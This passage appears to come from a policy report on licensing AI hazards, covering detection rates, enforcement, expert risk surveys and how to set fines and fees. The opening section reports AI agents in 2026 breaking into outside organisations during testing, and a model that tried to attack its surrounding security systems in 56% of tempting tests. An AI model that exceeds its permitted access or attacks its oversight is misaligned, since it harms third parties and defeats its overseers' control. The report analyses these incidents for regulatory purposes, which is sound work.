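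The table gives the delays in 2026, counted from the first day of each event. The Anthropic delay is counted from April, the assumed month of the first break-in.

| Event | What happened later | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | 5 days |
| The same attack | OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | 9 days |
| The same attack | OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August | 46 days |
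| First break-in by Claude models, in April | Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July | 91 to 120 days |
| OpenAI agent's contact with a chatbot, 20 September | OpenAI had published an account by 25 September | At most 5 days |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. New York's 72-hour reporting rule wouldn't have helped much if the 72 hours had started when OpenAI realised this, because nine days had already passed. A duty to monitor tests continuously would address the longer part of the delay.

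OpenAI says later tests indicate that the safeguards it then used for customers would have prevented the break-in. This suggests that it was supervising its customers' agents more closely than its own. A licence that covers only the sale of a model would not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them.

After the incident, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but even with no attempts in 100 such tests, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents at once would need a much lower rate, or a reliable way to stop the agents.

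### Why known cases don't give a detection probability

Like prosecutions for chip smuggling, the incidents in the table don't show how many cases nobody found.

Detection delays don't establish the chance of detection either, because they come only from break-ins that somebody eventually discovered. If half of all break-ins came to light within a week and nobody ever found the rest, the average known delay would be less than a week, but the chance of detection would be only one in two.

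A regulator can estimate how many attacks go undetected by comparing a provider's detections with victims' reports. Suppose the provider finds 60 attacks, victims report 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The provider found 12 of the 40 attacks that victims reported, or 30%. If it was equally likely to find attacks that victims did not report, its 60 cases are 30% of a total of 200, and 112 attacks are on neither list.

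That estimate depends on the two sources being independent. Clumsy attacks are easier for everyone to notice, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The regulator would also need victims to report attacks and providers to let it match the cases, including cases they would prefer not to publish.

The regulator could also plant its own cases of misuse. If authorised testers misuse 200 accounts in controlled conditions and a provider notices 120, the provider detects 60% of that kind of misuse. This figure is more useful than a count of banned accounts, but it applies to real attackers only if the testers behave like them. The regulator would have to repeat the exercise as models and attackers change. Tests on hosted models also would not measure misuse by people who run open-weight models at home.

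### What enforcement can do

Even where detection is good, the available penalty may not affect the person responsible.

| Case | Who may notice | What enforcement can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse on a hosted model | The provider or the victim | Suspend the account, and prosecute the person if the police can identify and reach them |
| Biological misuse on a hosted model | The provider, or a company that receives a DNA order | Suspend the account, refuse the order or prosecute |
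| Misuse of an open-weight model | The victim or a supplier | Prosecute the person, with no way to withdraw the model |
| An attack by a laboratory's own agents | The laboratory or the victim | Stop the test or training run, and fine the firm |

Suspension is quick because a provider doesn't have to prove a crime first. For a security firm that earns $2 million a year with a restricted model, losing access could hurt more than most fines. But when a thief has taken over an account, the thief loses nothing and suspension mainly punishes the owner. Hardware keys make accounts harder to steal, which also makes suspension a more effective penalty.

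A criminal who has no assets can still be prosecuted, but only if the police can identify and arrest him. A state-supported group abroad may face neither risk. Identity checks also help the police, because an attacker who had to prove his identity is easier to find than one who paid for an ordinary account with a stolen card.

A laboratory is easy to find and can usually pay a fine, but it is harder to show that it broke a rule, particularly when its agents did something nobody had told them to do. An order to stop work may matter more to the laboratory than a fine. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back its largest run until 28 August, a serious setback for a company competing to release the next model.

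A government can fine a developer for illegally publishing an open-weight model. The fine may discourage the next release, but it can't stop anyone from using copies already downloaded. Any test or condition for such a model therefore has to come before publication.

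## Ranking AI hazards by harm, demand and detection

The misuse of AI that is hardest to detect may also do the most harm. Someone who designs a virus with an open-weight model leaves far fewer traces than a company that fills a data centre with chips. To price both activities, a regulator has to know how harmful each one is, but for most AI hazards the best evidence is still expert opinion.

### What the expert surveys rank

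*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts in that field divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a less tangible harm, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

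The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The first two columns of figures apply if governments and companies add no new safeguards, and the last applies if they add practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
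| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The average score combines severity with probability, but it doesn't measure expected harm, because each step up the scale adds only one point while covering financial losses at least 100 times larger. A hazard certain to cost $1 billion, which is level 4, scores 4. A hazard with an even chance of costing almost nothing or $1 trillion scores 3, although its expected harm is 500 times larger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns of a similar mistake in everyday judgement, where people tend to dismiss unlikely events even when the consequences would be extreme.

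The experts disagreed most about the probability of a catastrophe, especially for risks with no track record, such as dangerous capabilities. Their estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

This list is also hard to turn into a list of licences. Regulators cannot license competitive dynamics, and "weapons and cyberattacks" puts hacking tools and the design of biological viruses in one category, although regulators would detect them in very different ways.

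Another survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, fixed the severity and asked only about probability. In May and June 2026, respondents estimated the chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median AI expert put the chance at 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) at 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which for the experts implies a chance of roughly 16% by that year.

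This is low compared with the Delphi study, in which 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Part of the gap comes from the Delphi study's broader definition, which included gradual and intangible harm. Even so, a fee based on one survey could be several times as high as one based on the other.

The forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and deliberate weaponization less often. Because the threshold is 50 deaths, a hazard that causes moderate accidents fairly often can rank above one that might kill millions.

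For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 what one thing worried them most about AI. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that extreme risks receive. But the survey measured neither severity nor probability, so a researcher who named misinformation may still think that a catastrophe is possible and would be far worse. The answers predate the AI agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026.

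### Tiers in law and company policy

Laws and company policies sort hazards into tiers without estimating how much harm to expect from each.

| Scheme | What decides the tier | Severity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, tiers for uses | The purpose of the system, such as social scoring (banned) or hiring (high-risk) | Yes | Yes, but for whole categories of use |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Capabilities, which the Act presumes are high above 10²⁵ training operations | Indirectly | No |
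| California's SB 53 | Whether an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage | Yes | Only that the risk is foreseeable and material |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | Whether a model makes existing routes to severe harm easier ("High") or opens new ones ("Critical") | Yes | Only that the harm is plausible |

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, which is close to expected harm. But it puts every hiring system in the same tier, whether the system screens ten applicants or ten million. OpenAI's levels describe what a model could do if misused, and a model stays at the same level even if the company halves the number of people who can use it. Both classifications can help a regulator decide which activities need a licence, but they don't contain the numbers needed to calculate a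 fee.

### Three hazards and one fine

The invented figures below show how much hazard rankings by harm, demand and detection can differ. Money is in millions of dollars, harm is the expected harm from one operation, and the fine for operating without a licence is always 500.

| Hazard | Expected harm | Detection probability | Clearing price | Highest enforceable fee | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
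| Large training run | 1,000 | 0.8 | 300 | 400 | 1,250 |
| Hosted cyber tool | 200 | 0.5 | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Biological design aid | 2,000 | 0.05 | 10 | 25 | 40,000 |

The biological aid does the most harm but has the lowest price on both market measures. Its clearing price is low because few businesses would pay much for it, and its highest enforceable fee is low because the authorities catch only one unlicensed user in 20. Deterring unlicensed users correctly would take a fine of $40 billion, which is 80 times the actual fine and far more than most of them could pay.

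In a permit market for these hazards, every clearing price is below the harm, which means the regulator has issued too many permits. The last licensed training run does 700 more harm than good, the last cyber tool 50 and the last biological aid 1,990. The market would still appear to work well, because every clearing price is also below the highest enforceable fee, so nobody has a financial reason to operate without a licence.

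Issuing fewer permits would raise the prices. This solves the problem for the cyber tool, because the price can rise to the full harm of 200 and stay below the expected fine of 250. The price can't rise above 400 for the training run or 25 for the biological aid, because developers would then carry on the activity without a permit.

### When a developer can switch to a worse hazard

Setting the same fine for all three activities also gives no extra reason to avoid the most harmful one. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), the economist George Stigler pointed out that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal $5,000. Marginal deterrence therefore requires penalties that rise with harm.

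Suppose the authorities had a 50% chance of detecting either the cyber tool or the biological aid. A developer without a licence would gain 300 from the cyber tool or 320 from the biological aid. The expected fine is 250 in both cases, so the developer chooses the biological aid, which earns it 20 more and does 1,800 more harm. Raising the fine for the biological aid above 540 would make the cyber tool more profitable.

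If the law doesn't allow fines above 500, the regulator can cut the fine for the cyber tool to 400 instead. The developer would then keep 100 from the cyber tool and only 70 from the biological aid. The cut does no harm because the expected fine for the cyber tool is still 200, which equals the harm it causes. But if the authorities detect the biological aid only 5% of the time, as in the table, the fine for the cyber tool would have to fall below 10 to keep it more profitable than the biological aid, which would leave the cyber tool almost unpunished.

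Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png worked out the best penalties for a range of offences in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (1994). In their model, people choose how harmful an act to commit, and the authorities monitor all acts at the same rate but can punish them differently. For the less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and some very minor acts should be legal. For the more harmful acts, it may rise by more or less than the harm, depending on the costs of monitoring and punishment. The assumption of equal monitoring suits a police patrol that might come across any kind of offence, but not AI hazards with very different detection probabilities, where penalties would have to rise much faster than harm to make up for poor detection.

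The EU AI Act partly follows the principle. The maximum fine for a banned use is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, compared with 3% or €15 million for most other violations. But the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models doesn't rise with the danger of the violation.

Licence fees need the same structure if developers can switch activities. Suppose a developer would gain 250 from the cyber tool and 130 from the biological aid. Without fees, it would choose the cyber tool, whose gain exceeds its harm by 50. The clearing prices in the table would make it switch to the biological aid, because it would keep 120 from the aid after fees but only 100 from the cyber tool. Society would then lose 1,870.

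Raising the fee for the biological aid to 25, the most the regulator can enforce, isn't enough, because the developer would still keep 105. The regulator would also have to cut the fee for the cyber tool to below 145. It would then be charging less than the harm for the cyber tool, which it could price correctly, only because it can't enforce a proper fee for the biological aid.

Under a cap, developers who switch to the biological aid bid up the price of its permits, but the number of permits stays the same. Once the price reaches 25, the cap no longer prevents further switching, because the next developers switch without a permit.

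How much this matters depends on which activities can replace each other. A security company is unlikely to take up virus design just because that licence is cheaper. But it might well publish its model's parameters if only hosted services needed a licence, or train several small models if only large training runs did. Some hazards also rise and fall together. If one large training run produces the model behind two hazardous tools, a higher price for training could reduce the use of both.

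### Better detection or larger fines

Larger fines usually cost the government less than better detection, but a theoretical paper, *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026), gives a reason to prefer detection. It studies organisations such as lenders, which can check whether applicants have faked their information.

In one model of auditing, an audit catches a faker with probability *p*, and the faker then loses Δ, which includes the approval they hoped for and any penalty. If faking gains an applicant *D* compared with their best honest option, they stop faking once *p*Δ is at least *D*. But audits also wrongly accuse some honest applicants, and the harm to them rises faster than the penalty. On these assumptions, the best Δ for society doesn't depend on *D*, so when the gain from cheating rises, the organisation should check more often and leave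 the penalty unchanged.

Let *q* be the share of honest applicants, *α* the rate of false accusations relative to correct ones, *c* the cost of full detection and *κ* the weight on harm to the innocent. If that harm grows with the square of Δ, the best Δ is √(2(*qα* + *c*)/*κqα*). For example, if *q* is 0.5, *α* is 0.1, *c* is 0.05 and *κ* is 1, the best Δ is 2. A gain from cheating of 0.4 then requires a detection probability of 20%, and a gain of 0.8 requires 40%.

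The result also assumes that the law caps the penalty, that detection costs money and that applicants know how likely an audit is. A lender that ignores the harm to innocent people would choose the largest penalty allowed and as few audits as possible. A licensing authority might do the same if politicians judged it only by how much misuse it deterred. In biology, a false accusation could end a scientist's career, so the argument for moderate penalties and more checks probably applies there too.

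The result concerns larger gains from cheating rather than larger harms, so it doesn't by itself justify more checks on the biological aid, which brings most users little profit. For that aid, the argument for better detection is that a fine of 500 is already too small and the regulator can't raise it.

Suppose, then, that the detection probability for the biological aid rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The highest enforceable fee increases tenfold to 250, and the fine needed falls from 40,000 to 4,000. This is a large improvement, but several problems remain:

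- The regulator can charge only an eighth of the harm, and even certain detection would support a fee of only 500.
- The highest enforceable fee is the same as for the cyber tool, which does a tenth of the harm, and still lower than for the training run.
- The clearing price stays at 10, because better detection doesn't make the biological aid more useful to its buyers.

Permit holders also behave as before, since they already preferred paying 10 to facing an expected fine of 25. The regulator benefits from the better detection only if it issues fewer permits or none.

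Low demand makes a ban more practical. With no licences on sale, an expected fine of 250 deters everyone who would gain less than that from the activity. This probably includes most commercial users if the last permit sold for only 10. The fine would do little to deter someone who wanted to start a pandemic.

The regulator must also decide where to add inspectors, and the most harmful activity isn't always the best place. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the next check should go where it deters the group of cheats most worth deterring. In the table, one more percentage point of detection adds 5 to any expected fine. Suppose the regulator has stopped issuing licences for training runs and biological aids, and four developers would each gain between 400 and 405 from a training run, while one would gain between 25 and 30 from a biological aid. An extra point of detection for training runs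 then prevents a net loss of about 2,390, compared with about 1,970 for biological aids.

This comparison assumes that developers can't switch from one hazard to another. A developer with two ways to cheat stops only when the expected fine exceeds the gain from both. Otherwise, more checks on training runs may just push it towards a hazard that inspectors rarely find.

How a government pays its inspectors also affects detection. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled private regulators that AI companies must hire. Companies see how much a regulator invests in detection before they decide whether to develop AI safely. If the government pays regulators only for the violations they find, a regulator good enough to deter violations earns nothing and has little reason to stay good. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss a violation they should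 have caught. This requires the government to discover what they missed, which would be hardest for the biological aid.

### How the public may read a low fee

A government might charge $400 million for a large training run and $25 million for a biological design aid only because officials rarely caught anyone using the aid without a licence. Many people would reasonably conclude that officials considered the aid much safer, because people are used to prices that rise with risk. Drivers with a record of accidents, for example, pay more for insurance.

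The closest evidence comes from the Israeli day-care centres, where parents may have concluded from a small fine that arriving late wasn't serious. Those parents paid the fine themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how the wider public would interpret a price that others pay. But the public already expects less harm from AI than experts do, and a misleading price could widen that gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public put the chance of a major harmful event by 2050 at 35%, little more than half the experts' figure.

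The misunderstanding could also make the hazard more dangerous. Legislators who think the biological aid is safe may cut its inspection budget. If the detection probability falls from 5% to 3%, the highest enforceable fee drops from 25 to 15, which makes the activity look even safer. Funding inspections from fees would have a similar effect, because 100 licences at the highest enforceable fee would bring in 40,000 for training runs but only 2,500 for biological aids, which are harder to inspect.

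The regulator could publish a hazard class separately from the price, so that the licence for the biological aid carried the highest danger rating and the lowest fee. It would then have to explain the difference, and an honest explanation would help people who want to cheat. If the regulator announced that the fee of 25 was the highest it could enforce with a fine of 500, anyone could calculate that the chance of being caught was 5%. Operators who had overestimated that chance might stop buying licences.

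A single registration fee would avoid this. If all three licences cost 20, the regulator could enforce the fee for each, and the prices wouldn't imply that one hazard was safer than another. The developer in the earlier example would also go back to the cyber tool, because it would keep 230 from that and only 110 from the biological aid. But a fee of 20 would deter hardly anyone, and the regulator would give up the 200 it could charge for the cyber tool, the only hazard in the table for which it can charge the full harm.
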